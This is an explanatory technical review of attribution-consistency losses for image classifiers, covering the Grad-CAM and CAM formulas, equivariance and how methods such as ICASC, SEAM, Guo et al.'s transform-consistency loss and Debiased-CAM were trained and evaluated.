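# Training image models for consistent Grad-CAM explanations: the consistency and contrastive losses

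## Grad-CAM heatmaps and how a training loss can act on them

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) shows which regions of an image led a neural network to a particular classification. It produces a heatmap, a coarse grid of numbers that software stretches over the image and colours. The numbers are high where the image supplied evidence for the class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Grad-CAM* as a generalisation of the older class activation mapping (CAM). A heatmap is one kind of attribution, which assigns importance to the parts of an input for one decision.

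These heatmaps are known to be inconsistent. If someone mirrors a photograph of a puma, the classifier will usually still answer "puma", but the highlighted region may not move to the mirrored position. It may spread out or land on the background. Most researchers concerned with bad heatmaps try to build a better heatmap method. A smaller group changes the classifier instead, by adding an attribution-consistency loss, a term in the training loss that grows when two heatmaps differ where they should agree. The two central examples are Grad-CAM consistency (GC) and Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC). *Explainable Models with Consistent Interpretations* (Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2021) uses GC to compare the heatmap of an image with the heatmap of a two-by-two collage that contains it. *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning* (Pillai, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2022) uses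 CGC to compare an image's heatmap with those of a flipped or cropped copy and of unrelated images.

### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier takes in pixels and returns one label from a fixed list. The classifiers in this literature are mostly convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of layers. Each layer slides small filters across the output of the layer below and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Each filter's responses form a grid called a feature map, or channel, in which each cell corresponds to a patch of the original image. Filters in the early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, while those in the last layers tend to respond to things like ears or wheels. The grids also get smaller in later layers. The last feature maps measure 14 by 14 cells in VGG, an older network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and 13 by 13 in the even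 older AlexNet. Grad-CAM heatmaps look blurry when enlarged to the size of the photograph because these grids are so coarse.

After the last convolutional layer, the network reduces its feature maps to one number per class, called the class score or logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for dog, cat and horse become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

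Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce a loss. The standard loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the photograph shows a dog and 2.41 if it shows a horse. The formula has no term for where in the picture the evidence lay.

### The two heatmap formulas

CAM came first. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks that have a very simple ending: the network averages each feature map over all its cells (global average pooling), and one linear layer turns those averages into logits. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of cells, and $w^c_k$ for the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$. The logit is then

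$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}.$$

Since both operations are sums, their order does not matter, and one can add up the channels first and average over space afterwards. The intermediate result is the class activation map:

$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

So in such a network the logit is simply the average of the map, and each cell of the map is that location's contribution to the score. (Zhou and colleagues sum over the cells where others average them, a difference of a constant factor.)

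But the formula only works for networks with this ending. To use CAM on VGG, Zhou and colleagues had to remove its fully connected layers and retrain it. On ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, the retrained network's top guess was wrong 33.4% of the time, compared with 30.4% for the intact VGG-16 that Selvaraju and colleagues tested.

Grad-CAM replaces the output weight with a gradient, which any differentiable network can supply. The gradient $\partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}$ measures how much the class score would change if the value in one cell of one feature map rose a little. Averaged over the cells, it gives a weight for the whole channel:

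$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad g^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included it because negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture. When they drew boxes around the hot regions and compared them with the annotated objects in ImageNet, the error was 59.65% with ReLU and 74.98% without it.

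A network with two feature maps of four cells each is enough to see the arithmetic. Let

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad \alpha_1=0.5,\quad \alpha_2=-0.25.$$

The first channel responds in the top left corner and counts in favour of the class. The second responds at the bottom right and counts against it. The weighted sum has 2 at the top left and −0.5 at the bottom right, and the ReLU removes the negative entry:

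$$g=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

### When Grad-CAM and CAM coincide

Suppose the network does end in average pooling and one linear layer. Differentiating the logit formula above with respect to a single cell gives

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}.$$

The right-hand side contains neither $i$ nor $j$, nor anything about the image. The gradient is a constant, an output weight divided by the number of cells. Its average over the cells is the same constant, so $\alpha^c_k = w^c_k/Z$, and

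$$g^c = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(M^c).$$

Grad-CAM on the last convolutional layer is therefore CAM with its negative cells set to zero, up to a scale factor. Selvaraju and colleagues derive the same result in an appendix and drop the factor $1/Z$ because normalising the heatmap for display cancels it.

The toy network fits this case if its output weights are 2 and −1, because dividing them by the number of cells, four, gives the channel weights 0.5 and −0.25. Its CAM is 8 in the top left cell and −2 in the bottom right, and averages 1.5 over the four cells. The logit computed directly is $2\times 1 - 1\times 0.5 = 1.5$, the same as this average.

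Much of this research uses ResNets, which end in this way. For these networks, a loss on last-layer Grad-CAM heatmaps is a loss on the feature maps from which the network computes its answer, with the same weights for every image.

### Equivariance

Let $T$ be a spatial transformation such as a flip, a shift or a zoom, and let $g(x)$ be the heatmap for image $x$. The heatmap is equivariant under $T$ if

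$$g(T(x)) = T(g(x)).$$

In words, transforming the picture and then computing the heatmap gives the same result as computing the heatmap and then transforming it. The classifier $f$ should instead be invariant, $f(T(x)) = f(x)$, because a mirrored dog still has the label "dog".

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) argue in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* that if a model's output is exactly invariant under a group of symmetries, a faithful attribution must move with the input, because the model treats the original and transformed inputs the same way. They measure how closely a method meets this requirement by taking the cosine similarity between the attribution for the transformed input, $g(T(x))$, and the transformed attribution for the original input, $T(g(x))$, and averaging it over all transformations in the group. A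 score of 1 means exact equivariance.

Flip the toy image from left to right. The heatmap ought to become

$$T(g(x))=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

If both feature maps flip along with the picture, the weighted sum has 2 at the top right and −0.5 at the bottom left, and after the ReLU the heatmap is exactly this one. The flip respects equivariance. Now suppose that the second channel flips as it should, but the first still responds at the top left, where the flipped picture shows, say, only grass. The heatmap is then

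$$g(T(x))=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which has no overlap with the heatmap it should match. The cosine similarity is 0. Averaged with the trivial transformation that leaves the picture as it is, and always scores 1, the network gets 0.5 on Crabbé and van der Schaar's measure, where the well-behaved one gets 1.

Their definition covers only reversible transformations, such as flips and cyclic shifts. It excludes crops, because they discard pixels. The losses in this literature still use crops and apply the same crop to the heatmap, which works as long as the object remains in the frame.

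### Why augmentation does not settle the matter

Computer vision developers almost always train classifiers on flipped, cropped and rescaled copies of their images as well, a practice called data augmentation. One could object that this alone should make the heatmaps equivariant.

The toy network shows why training on augmented copies need not make the heatmaps consistent. In both versions of the flipped image, the first feature map has a single 4 in it, so its average is 1, and the second has an average of 0.5, which gives a logit of 1.5. With one rival class at a logit of 0, the correct class has a probability of 0.82 and the cross-entropy is 0.20, whether the evidence is on the dog or on the grass. An augmented copy comes with only the original's label, which constrains the prediction but not the location of the evidence, because average pooling discards that location before the loss is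 computed.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-supervised Equivariant Attention Mechanism for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, make this argument by comparing classification with segmentation, where the task is to label every pixel. A developer who flips a training image for segmentation also flips its pixel labels, which implicitly teaches the network equivariance. Training with one label per image doesn't teach this. Wang and colleagues found that rescaling an image alone markedly changed the CAMs of an ordinarily trained classifier. Patel and Dolz (2021), in *Weakly supervised segmentation with cross-modality equivariant constraints*, report the same problem in medical images and attribute it to the pooling step. The CGC experiments by Pillai and colleagues also support the argument, because they trained their baseline classifier with the same augmentations that their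 loss uses, and its heatmaps still failed to follow the transformed images.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested whether consistent predictions imply consistent explanations, using small networks for heartbeat recordings and greyscale images of clothing. They replaced the final pooling layer with one that keeps positions separate, so the architecture no longer guaranteed invariance to shifts, and then trained one copy of each network on randomly shifted data. That copy's predictions became almost invariant, but its attributions still fell far short of shifting with the input. They also tracked networks biased towards invariance to rotations and reflections during training, and found that the predictions stayed nearly invariant while the equivariance of the gradients deteriorated badly. Their attributions assign importance to individual input values, so the size of the effect may differ for Grad-CAM,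 but their warning that consistent predictions do not guarantee consistent explanations still applies.

Ordinary heatmaps still follow transformations of the image to some extent. A convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere, so when an object shifts, its feature-map response mostly shifts too. Convolution has no such mechanism for mirror images or changes of scale, so the network can only learn to handle those through training.

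### Adding a heatmap term to the loss

If the classification loss is blind to location, the obvious remedy is a second term that is not:

$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda\, L_{heat}.$$

$L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy, $L_{heat}$ measures disagreement between heatmaps, and lambda sets the weight of $L_{heat}$ relative to $L_{CE}$. When lambda is zero, this is ordinary training. Increasing lambda puts more emphasis on heatmap agreement, which can reduce accuracy. The value of lambda means little on its own because it depends on the units of $L_{heat}$, so a value that suits one heatmap loss is no guide to a sensible value for another.

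The plainest choice for the heatmap term turns the definition of equivariance into a penalty. Wang and colleagues use the sum of absolute differences,

$$L_{heat} = \lVert g(T(x)) - T(g(x)) \rVert_1,$$

with the CAM in the role of $g$, and Patel and Dolz use squared differences. For the misbehaving toy network the penalty is 4, two units missing at the top right and two too many at the top left. With a lambda of 0.1 the total loss is 0.60, against 0.20 for the network whose heatmap flips properly. Gradient descent now has a reason to prefer the second network to the first.

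This method needs no hand-drawn correct heatmaps, which is a large part of its appeal. An alternative is to collect outlines of the objects and train the heatmap to fill them. Pillai and Pirsiavash object that outlines are expensive to collect and are the wrong target. A classifier may properly recognise a dog by its head, and a loss that requires the heatmap to cover the whole body would penalise it for that.

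Useless heatmaps can satisfy a penalty that only rewards agreement. For example, a grid with the same value in every cell, such as all zeros, is its own mirror image, and so is a blob in the exact centre. Wang and colleagues ran into a similar problem with their method, which contains a module that refines the CAMs. When they first applied the penalty between two refined maps, the network soon assigned all pixels of an image to one class, so they compared each refined map with an unrefined one instead. GC and CGC use other images to prevent this kind of failure. GC requires the heatmap to stay dark on the other images, and CGC requires it to differ from their heatmaps. Both also normalise the heatmaps before comparing them, so a network cannot lower the penalty by shrinking every value.

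### Gradients of gradients

Optimising $L_{heat}$ is harder than writing it down. Training needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's parameters $\theta$, hence the derivative of the heatmap. Leaving the ReLU aside, the product rule gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\sum_k \alpha_k A^k = \sum_k\Big(\alpha_k\frac{\partial A^k}{\partial\theta} + A^k\frac{\partial \alpha_k}{\partial\theta}\Big).$$

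The first part, how the feature maps change with the parameters, is routine. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing such derivatives by working backwards through the layers, handles it in every training step. The second part is more awkward because each $\alpha_k$ is already a derivative of the class score, so $\partial\alpha_k/\partial\theta$ is a second derivative.

Software handles this by backpropagating twice. It runs the image forward to the class score, then backpropagates from the score to the chosen layer to obtain the $\alpha_k$, and builds the heatmap and its loss from the result. It then backpropagates from the loss through both the forward computation and the first backward pass. Ordinary training can discard the intermediate values of a backward pass as it goes, but here they must stay in memory until the second pass has used them. The second pass therefore adds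 to both memory use and training time, but it takes little extra programming because PyTorch, the library that Pillai and Pirsiavash used, does it automatically. As a rough measure of the added time, Pillai and colleagues report about 100 hours of training for a ResNet50 with CGC and about 70 without.

*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) works out the mathematics of losses that contain derivatives with respect to the input image, a technique that dates from 1992. Grad-CAM takes derivatives with respect to an intermediate layer instead, but the same mechanics apply over fewer layers. Etmann found that backpropagation rules written specifically for these losses can cut the computation by about a third for some penalties. The paper also shows that these losses have jumps in ReLU networks, because the slope of the network's output changes abruptly at certain points. This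 seems to do little harm in practice, because training averages the loss over batches of many images.

The average-pooling case avoids most of this difficulty because $\alpha_k$ equals $w_k/Z$, a parameter divided by a constant, which is easy to differentiate. One can compute the heatmap as a CAM in the forward pass and backpropagate once. Computing the gradient anyway gives the same answer with some unnecessary work. The remaining extra computation is running the transformed images through the network. Second derivatives matter mainly when the heatmap comes from an earlier layer, or when the network ends in several fully connected layers, as AlexNet and VGG do.

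### What a better heatmap could mean

Papers in this area tend to announce that their heatmaps have improved, and it is easy to miss that the word covers at least three different things. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, separate them as follows:

- Transformation consistency: the heatmap responds to a transformation of the image as it should. This is equivariance, and it is what the losses directly train.
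- Localisation: the heatmap falls on the object, or in medicine the lesion, that a human annotator has marked.
- Faithfulness: the regions that the heatmap marks as important are those that change the model's output when someone alters them.

For consistency, the cosine score above is one direct measure, and the value of the consistency loss on unseen images is another.

Localisation has two common metrics. The Pointing Game looks only at the hottest point of each heatmap and counts a hit if it lies on the annotated object. The score is the percentage of hits. Evaluators often allow some tolerance. Pillai and Pirsiavash widen the object by 15 pixels on images 224 pixels across, so their scores are not comparable with scores from a stricter version. Content Heatmap, which Akter and colleagues use under the name Relevance Mass Accuracy, counts all of the heat and gives the percentage of it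 that lies inside the annotated region. Take the heatmap

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

for an object that occupies the top left cell. The Pointing Game records a hit. Content Heatmap is only 40%, since 4 of the 10 units lie on the object.

A perfectly uniform heatmap gets a Content Heatmap score equal to the share of the image the object fills, here 25%, so large objects make every method look good. The score also depends on whether the annotation is an outline or a rectangle, because the corners of a rectangle contain background that then counts as object. An advantage of the metric is that it does not require the heat to cover the whole object, so a map concentrated on the dog's head can reach 100%.

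Measuring faithfulness requires experiments on the model. The deletion test removes pixels in order, hottest first, and records the probability of the class after each step. If the heatmap ranked the pixels well, the probability falls early and the area under the curve (Deletion AUC) is small. For example, if the probability starts at 0.9 and the test removes the image in four equal steps, a good ranking might produce probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, for an area of 0.275, while a poor one might produce 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, for an area of 0.625. The insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a high Insertion AUC is better.

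Both numbers depend on choices unrelated to the heatmap, such as whether removed pixels are greyed out or blurred. Computing them also requires running the classifier on partly erased images unlike any in its training data. Akter and colleagues treat the numbers as partial evidence of what a model relies on, which seems right.

A heatmap can have any combination of the three properties. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) note in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* that a sharp map can be unfaithful and that a faithful one can expose an unwanted shortcut in the model. Akter and colleagues found that CGC moved heatmaps on brain scans towards the tumour but did not consistently make them more faithful. In the simplest case, from Pillai and Pirsiavash, most of the training photographs of a certain fish show somebody holding it, so the classifier may learn to recognise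 the hand. A heatmap that stays on the hand through every flip and crop is then both consistent and faithful, even though it misses the fish.

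## 2018 to 2020: making class heatmaps agree in order to raise accuracy

The first researchers to train explanations relied on people to mark where the evidence should lie. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised a network for being sensitive to pixels that an annotator had marked as irrelevant. One of their tests used handwritten digits with a grey patch in a corner, whose shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network read only 55% of the test digits correctly. One trained with the penalty read about 96% correctly, as did the same network on digits without patches. Li, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Tell Me Where to Look*, penalised the squared difference between a Grad-CAM heatmap and a hand-drawn outline of the object. An ordinarily trained network had learned to recognise boats by the water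 around them, and it got only 36% right on 100 photographs that showed either boats without water or water without boats. With 78 outlined boats in training, their method got 84% right.

Drawing outlines is slow, and Li and colleagues used as few as they could. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) later showed that less annotation can be enough. Bounding boxes on 1% of the images improved localisation, and boxes on 10% worked about as well as boxes on all of them. Reducing the annotation does not resolve the objection that a classifier may properly use only part of an object, though. Li and colleagues wanted the heatmap to cover the whole object because they meant to use it for segmentation.

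Between 2018 and 2020, three groups trained models by comparing heatmaps with one another rather than with outlines. Two groups wanted more accurate classifiers, and the third wanted better segmentation.

### ICASC: separating a class from its closest rival

In *Sharpen Focus*, Lezi Wang, Wu and colleagues (2018) started with ImageNet photographs that a VGG-19 network misclassified and drew a Grad-CAM heatmap for each of the network's top five guesses. In the last convolutional layer, the heatmap for the correct class largely overlapped the heatmaps for the wrong ones. In an earlier layer the heatmaps overlapped less, but they also strayed off the object. The group's method, Improving Classification with Attention Separation and Consistency (ICASC), adds losses meant to keep the heatmaps separate and on the object. These papers usually call a heatmap "attention".

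The attention separation loss compares the heatmap $A^T$ for the true class with the heatmap $A^R$ for the wrong class that the network currently finds most probable:

$$L_{AS} = 2\,\frac{\sum_{ij}\min(A^T_{ij},A^R_{ij})\,m_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}(A^T_{ij}+A^R_{ij})}.$$

The mask $m$ is close to 1 where the last layer's heatmap for the true class exceeds 55% of its maximum, and close to 0 elsewhere. Take

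$$A^T=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^R=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Only the top left cell passes the mask. The smaller of the two values there is 1 and the two maps add up to 8, so the loss is 0.25. It would be 0.75 if the rival's map were identical to the true one, and zero if the rival had no heat in that cell. As written, the formula does not normalise the maps, so a network can also lower the loss by shrinking the rival's map everywhere. In a network that ends in average pooling, a smaller map would mean less evidence for the wrong class, which may partly explain why the loss helps accuracy.

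The attention consistency loss compares two layers. It involves no flips or crops:

$$L_{AC} = 0.8 - \frac{\sum_{ij}A^{in}_{ij}\,m_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}A^{in}_{ij}}.$$

Here $A^{in}$ is the true class's heatmap at the earlier layer, and the fraction is the share of its heat that falls inside the region highlighted by the last layer's heatmap. This is the same calculation as Content Heatmap, with the network's own last-layer heatmap in place of the human annotation. So if the last layer's heatmap highlights the wrong region, the loss trains the earlier layer to highlight that region too. The full training loss is the sum of the classification loss, the separation loss at both layers and the consistency loss, with equal weights.

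ICASC also changes how the heatmap is computed. Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient, and at earlier layers, negative gradients from the background can dominate that average. For example, a channel with a gradient of 0.8 in one object cell and −0.4 in each of three background cells gets a weight of −0.1, so it counts against the class. Lezi Wang and colleagues set negative gradients to zero before averaging, which raises the weight to 0.2. In the last layer of a ResNet, where a channel's gradient is the same in every cell, this drops every channel with a negative output weight for the class. The heatmap then leaves out the evidence against the class.

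The paper's abstract gives accuracy gains of 3.33 points on CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes), 0.92 on ImageNet and 4.8 on CUB-200 (photographs of 200 bird species). The last two figures overstate the improvement. The ImageNet gain comes from a test that combines predictions from ten crops of each picture, and it falls to 0.39 with one view per picture. The CUB-200 gain comes from comparing a ResNet-101 with ICASC to a plain ResNet-50, a smaller network. When both use the same network, the gain is 4.5 points for ResNet-50 and 4.0 for ResNet-101. These gains are still large, but MAMC, a competing method designed for such fine distinctions, matched ICASC's accuracy exactly on both networks.

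The table gives results for one view per picture. They are percentages of correct answers, except for PASCAL VOC, where pictures can have several labels and the measure is average precision.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | ICASC with Grad-CAM | ICASC with altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 72.78 | 74.02 | 76.11 |
| Caltech-256, ResNet-18 | 80.01 | 80.28 | 81.32 |
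| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 69.51 | 69.84 | 69.90 |
| CUB-200, ResNet-50 | 81.70 | 85.45 | 86.20 |
| PASCAL VOC 2012, ResNet-18 | 77.44 | 82.12 | 83.17 |

Much of the gain on CIFAR-100 and Caltech-256 depends on the altered weights. With standard Grad-CAM, the gain is only 1.24 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.27 points on Caltech-256.

An ablation on the bird photographs added the losses one at a time. The separation loss at the earlier layer, which pushes the heatmaps of two classes apart, raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 81.70% to 85.15%, about three quarters of the total gain. The consistency loss, which makes the heatmaps of two layers agree, added 0.62 points to reach 85.77%, and the separation loss at the last layer brought accuracy to 86.20%.

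### Guo and colleagues: matching heatmaps across flips and scales

In *Visual Attention Consistency under Image Transforms for Multi-Label Image Classification* (2019), Guo, Zheng and colleagues trained a model so that its heatmaps for an image and a transformed copy would agree. The model gave each picture several labels, such as "sunglasses" and "jeans". Their reason for avoiding outlines was that annotators may disagree about which part of a photograph shows that somebody is between 18 and 60.

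Their network has two branches with shared weights. The image $I$ goes through one and the transformed image $T(I)$ through the other. Each branch produces a CAM for every label, including labels that don't apply to the picture. The training code then transforms the first branch's heatmaps and takes the mean squared difference from the second branch's:

$$L_{heat}=\frac{1}{NLZ}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\big\lVert T(g_j(I_i))-g_j(T(I_i))\big\rVert^2,$$

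where $N$ is the number of images, $L$ the number of labels and $Z$ the number of cells in a heatmap. Changes of scale need an extra step, because an image 224 pixels wide gives a heatmap 7 cells wide and one of 192 pixels gives 6. Guo and colleagues enlarge both to 42 cells, the lowest common multiple. They start from a network already trained on ImageNet and fine-tune it with lambda at 1, since the two losses are of similar size at the outset. The finished classifier needs only one branch, so it costs no more to run than an ordinary one.

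The most informative experiment used WIDER Attribute, which contains photographs of people with 14 labels such as "hat" and "long sleeves". The measure was mean average precision, which is high when the network ranks pictures that have a label above those that lack it. A ResNet-50 trained without transformed images scored 83.4%. For each transformation, Guo and colleagues then trained one network with augmentation alone and another with the consistency loss. According to the *Supplementary Materials*, the augmentation networks had the same two branches and lacked only the consistency term, which makes them a fair control.

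| Transformation | Augmentation only | With consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by 32 pixels | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| Reduction to 192 pixels | 83.9 | 85.6 |
| Horizontal flip | 84.2 | 86.3 |

With flips, augmentation raised the score by 0.8 points and the consistency loss added another 2.1. Using shifts instead barely raised the score, as expected if convolution already makes heatmaps move with the image. Flips and scaling together reached 86.8%, but there is no augmentation-only result to compare that with. The score for flips was not very sensitive to lambda, staying between 85.0% and 86.3% for values from 0.1 to 20, always above augmentation alone.

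The evidence from the other two datasets is weaker. Guo and colleagues compared their method with a baseline that was not trained on the transformed images, so some of the improvement may come from ordinary data augmentation. On MS-COCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes with 80 object labels, mean average precision rose from 74.9% to 77.5% with a ResNet-101. On PA-100K, a set of 100,000 pedestrian images, the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false labels, rose from 85.86% to 87.59%, and mean accuracy over the labels rose from 78.12% to 79.16%.

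On PA-100K that suspicion looks justified. *Rethinking of Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2021) re-ran several methods with the same ResNet-50, optimiser and random flips. The consistency method had a mean accuracy of 80.11% and an F1 score of 86.45%, against 80.38% and 87.05% for the plain network. The study also found that the baselines in earlier papers on this dataset differed by up to 1.81 points in mean accuracy, more than the 1.04 points that Guo and colleagues had gained. The result on WIDER Attribute had a proper control and remains valid, but it does not seem to carry over to every dataset.

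Guo and colleagues also measured how much the heatmaps still disagreed on the WIDER Attribute test images. The loss fell from 93.23 to 2.85 for flips and from 64.34 to 0.74 for scaling. A drop was expected, but its size is hard to interpret because the loss uses raw CAM values. Halving every heatmap value would cut the loss to a quarter without changing which regions the heatmaps highlight.

### SEAM: equivariant heatmaps as rough outlines

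Yude Wang and colleagues used an equivariance penalty for weakly supervised segmentation, where the developer has labels only for whole images but wants one for every pixel. The usual method is to train a classifier, treat its CAMs as rough outlines, and train a segmentation network on those outlines. A heatmap that marks only a dog's head is a poor outline of the dog, even if the classifier needs only the head.

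Their Self-supervised Equivariant Attention Mechanism (SEAM) combines the penalty on CAMs with the refining module already mentioned, the pixel correlation module. The module replaces the class scores in each cell with a weighted average of the scores in cells that look similar. If $\hat y_j$ is the original CAM at cell $j$ and $x_j$ describes that cell's appearance, the refined value is

$$y_i=\frac{1}{C_i}\sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\theta(x_i),\theta(x_j))\big)\,\hat y_j,$$

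where $\theta$ is a small learned layer and $C_i$ makes the weights add up to one. If the head and the flank of a dog have similar fur, heat spreads from one to the other.

The formula also suggests how the refined maps could degenerate when Yude Wang and colleagues first compared them only with each other. If $\theta$ makes all cells look alike, every cell receives the same average and hence the same class, and two such maps agree under any transformation. The loss that cured this compares refined with unrefined maps across the branches, with $o$ for the original image and $t$ for the transformed one:

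$$L_{ECR}=\lVert T(y^o)-\hat y^t\rVert_1+\lVert T(\hat y^o)-y^t\rVert_1.$$

The classification loss acts directly on the unrefined maps, which still vary from place to place, so a refined map with one class everywhere is no longer an easy way to get a low training loss.

Yude Wang and colleagues tested the outlines on PASCAL VOC 2012, which has 20 object classes. They measured mean intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the classes. Ordinary CAMs scored 47.43%. The equivariance penalty alone raised this to 49.90%, and the module with its cross-branch loss brought a larger gain, to 55.08%. Concentrating that loss on the worst-matched pixels gave 55.41%. During training, Wang's team blocked gradients from the module to the classifier so that refinement would not disturb the original CAMs. The module's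 part of the gain therefore reflects better processing of the heatmap, while the basis for the classifier's answer stayed the same.

Training the ordinary classifier on a wider range of image sizes lowered its score to 46.72%, which is more evidence that augmentation does not replace an equivariance penalty. SEAM's scores also varied less with the size of the test images. At half, normal, one and a half times and double size, they ranged from 49.35% to 52.25%, while the ordinary CAMs' scores ranged from 40.17% to 47.51%.

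Rescaling was also the only transformation that helped SEAM much. Adding flips to rescaling raised the score from 55.41% to 55.50%, and adding rotations lowered it to 53.13%. The authors suggest that the CAMs of flipped and rotated images are too similar to teach the network much. Guo and colleagues had found flips the most useful, so the best transformation seems to depend on the task and the network.

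With SEAM's outlines as training labels, the final segmentation network scored 64.5% on the validation images and 65.7% on the test images, compared with 59.7% and 61.9% for the baseline. The test score was the best at the time for a method that used only image labels.

### What accuracy and overlap leave open

None of the three groups used insertion, deletion or any similar test to check whether training made the heatmaps reflect the classifier's decisions more accurately.

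Lezi Wang and colleagues measured localisation only to compare heatmap formulas on an ordinarily trained VGG-19. Their altered weights gave better starting points for segmentation than Grad-CAM, scoring 57.97 against 56.65. For the networks trained with ICASC, they report accuracy, the gap in probability between the true class and its rival, and example pictures. In one example, an ordinarily trained network classifies a cake as a fried egg, and its heatmaps for both classes lie on the fruit and cream in the middle. After ICASC training, the "fried egg" heatmap moves to the cream on the right and the network classifies the image correctly. The cream is a plausible cause of the error, but nobody covered it to see whether the "fried egg" score fell.

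Guo and colleagues argued that good heatmaps usually go with good classification. In their two example photographs, the score for "sunglasses" approached the correct value during training as the heatmap concentrated on the face. Both changes could simply be effects of the network improving.

SEAM's metric has a different problem. It scores heatmaps by how well they cover the whole object, regardless of which part the classifier uses. Pillai and colleagues later criticised most earlier consistency work for judging heatmaps this way.

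Higher accuracy is no substitute for such a test either. In visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture, the methods HINT and SCR train the model to rely on the image regions that people consider important. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) replaced the human importance scores with random numbers and got similar improvements, even with new numbers in every pass through the data. The extra loss evidently helped for some reason other than directing the model to the right regions.

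An experiment by Guo and colleagues supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. They applied their flip penalty at three points in the network. It gave 86.3% when applied to the heatmaps, 85.1% when applied to the raw feature maps, and 85.4% when applied to the final label predictions, which contain no locations. Augmentation alone gave 84.2%, so the penalty on label predictions achieved more than half of the heatmap penalty's gain without comparing any heatmaps.

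## 2020 to 2021: matching heatmaps on unlabelled and degraded images

In 2020 and 2021, three groups used a network's heatmap of a clean image as the target for the heatmap of a changed copy, so the quality of the target depended on the network that produced it. One group wanted the heatmaps of blurred photographs to look like those of sharp ones. The other two wanted to train classifiers partly on unlabelled images, which is possible because the network's top guess can replace the missing label.

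### Debiased-CAM: recovering the heatmap of the sharp image

Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2020), in *Debiased-CAM for bias-agnostic faithful visual explanations of deep convolutional networks*, were interested in wearable cameras, whose pictures blur when the wearer moves. Some of these cameras also blur pictures on purpose to protect privacy. A classifier can often still name the object in a blurred picture, but its Grad-CAM heatmap shifts. In one example, the heatmap for "fish" moves from the fish to the man in the photograph. Zhang et al. call any such degradation of the image "bias".

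The method uses two networks. The first, which has only seen sharp images, produces a heatmap $\widetilde M$ of the sharp picture. The second receives the blurred copy and learns both to give the right label and to reproduce that heatmap:

$$L = L_y(y,\hat y) + \omega_M\, L_M(\widetilde M,\widehat M).$$

Here $\widehat M$ is the second network's heatmap, and $\omega_M$ corresponds to lambda. Blurring does not move anything in the image, so the two heatmaps need no alignment.

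In the simplest version, the heatmap term supplied no gradient to the network's weights. Zhang's group therefore built Grad-CAM into the network as a second prediction task, adding three layers that compute the gradients, the channel weights and the heatmap, so that backpropagation can pass through the heatmap's computation. The extra layers have no trainable weights, so training can improve the heatmap only by changing the layers that also produce the label. As a third task, the network estimates how degraded the picture is, since nobody knows this in advance for a real photograph.

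The 2020 version tested the method on blurred photographs from ten ImageNet classes, on blurred wearable-camera pictures labelled by activity, on captions for blurred photographs, and on wearable-camera pictures with the wrong colour balance. A version published in 2022 at CHI, a human-computer interaction conference, added pictures darkened by mixing in a night-time photograph of the same scene.

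The main score was the correlation between the heatmaps for the degraded and sharp images. Zhang and colleagues call this "CAM faithfulness", but it measures consistency. They acknowledge that the ordinary network's drifting heatmaps correctly reflect its reasoning, but object that these heatmaps do not match what people expect.

On the blurred activity pictures, Debiased-CAM raised the correlation by up to 229% over the network trained on sharp images, while ordinary fine-tuning on blurred images raised it by less than 44%. For captions the gain was up to 224%, but the correlations were low for every model, and percentage gains look large when the starting value is small. Debiased-CAM also improved prediction. On the ten ImageNet classes, its gain over the ordinary network was up to 2.33 times the gain from fine-tuning.

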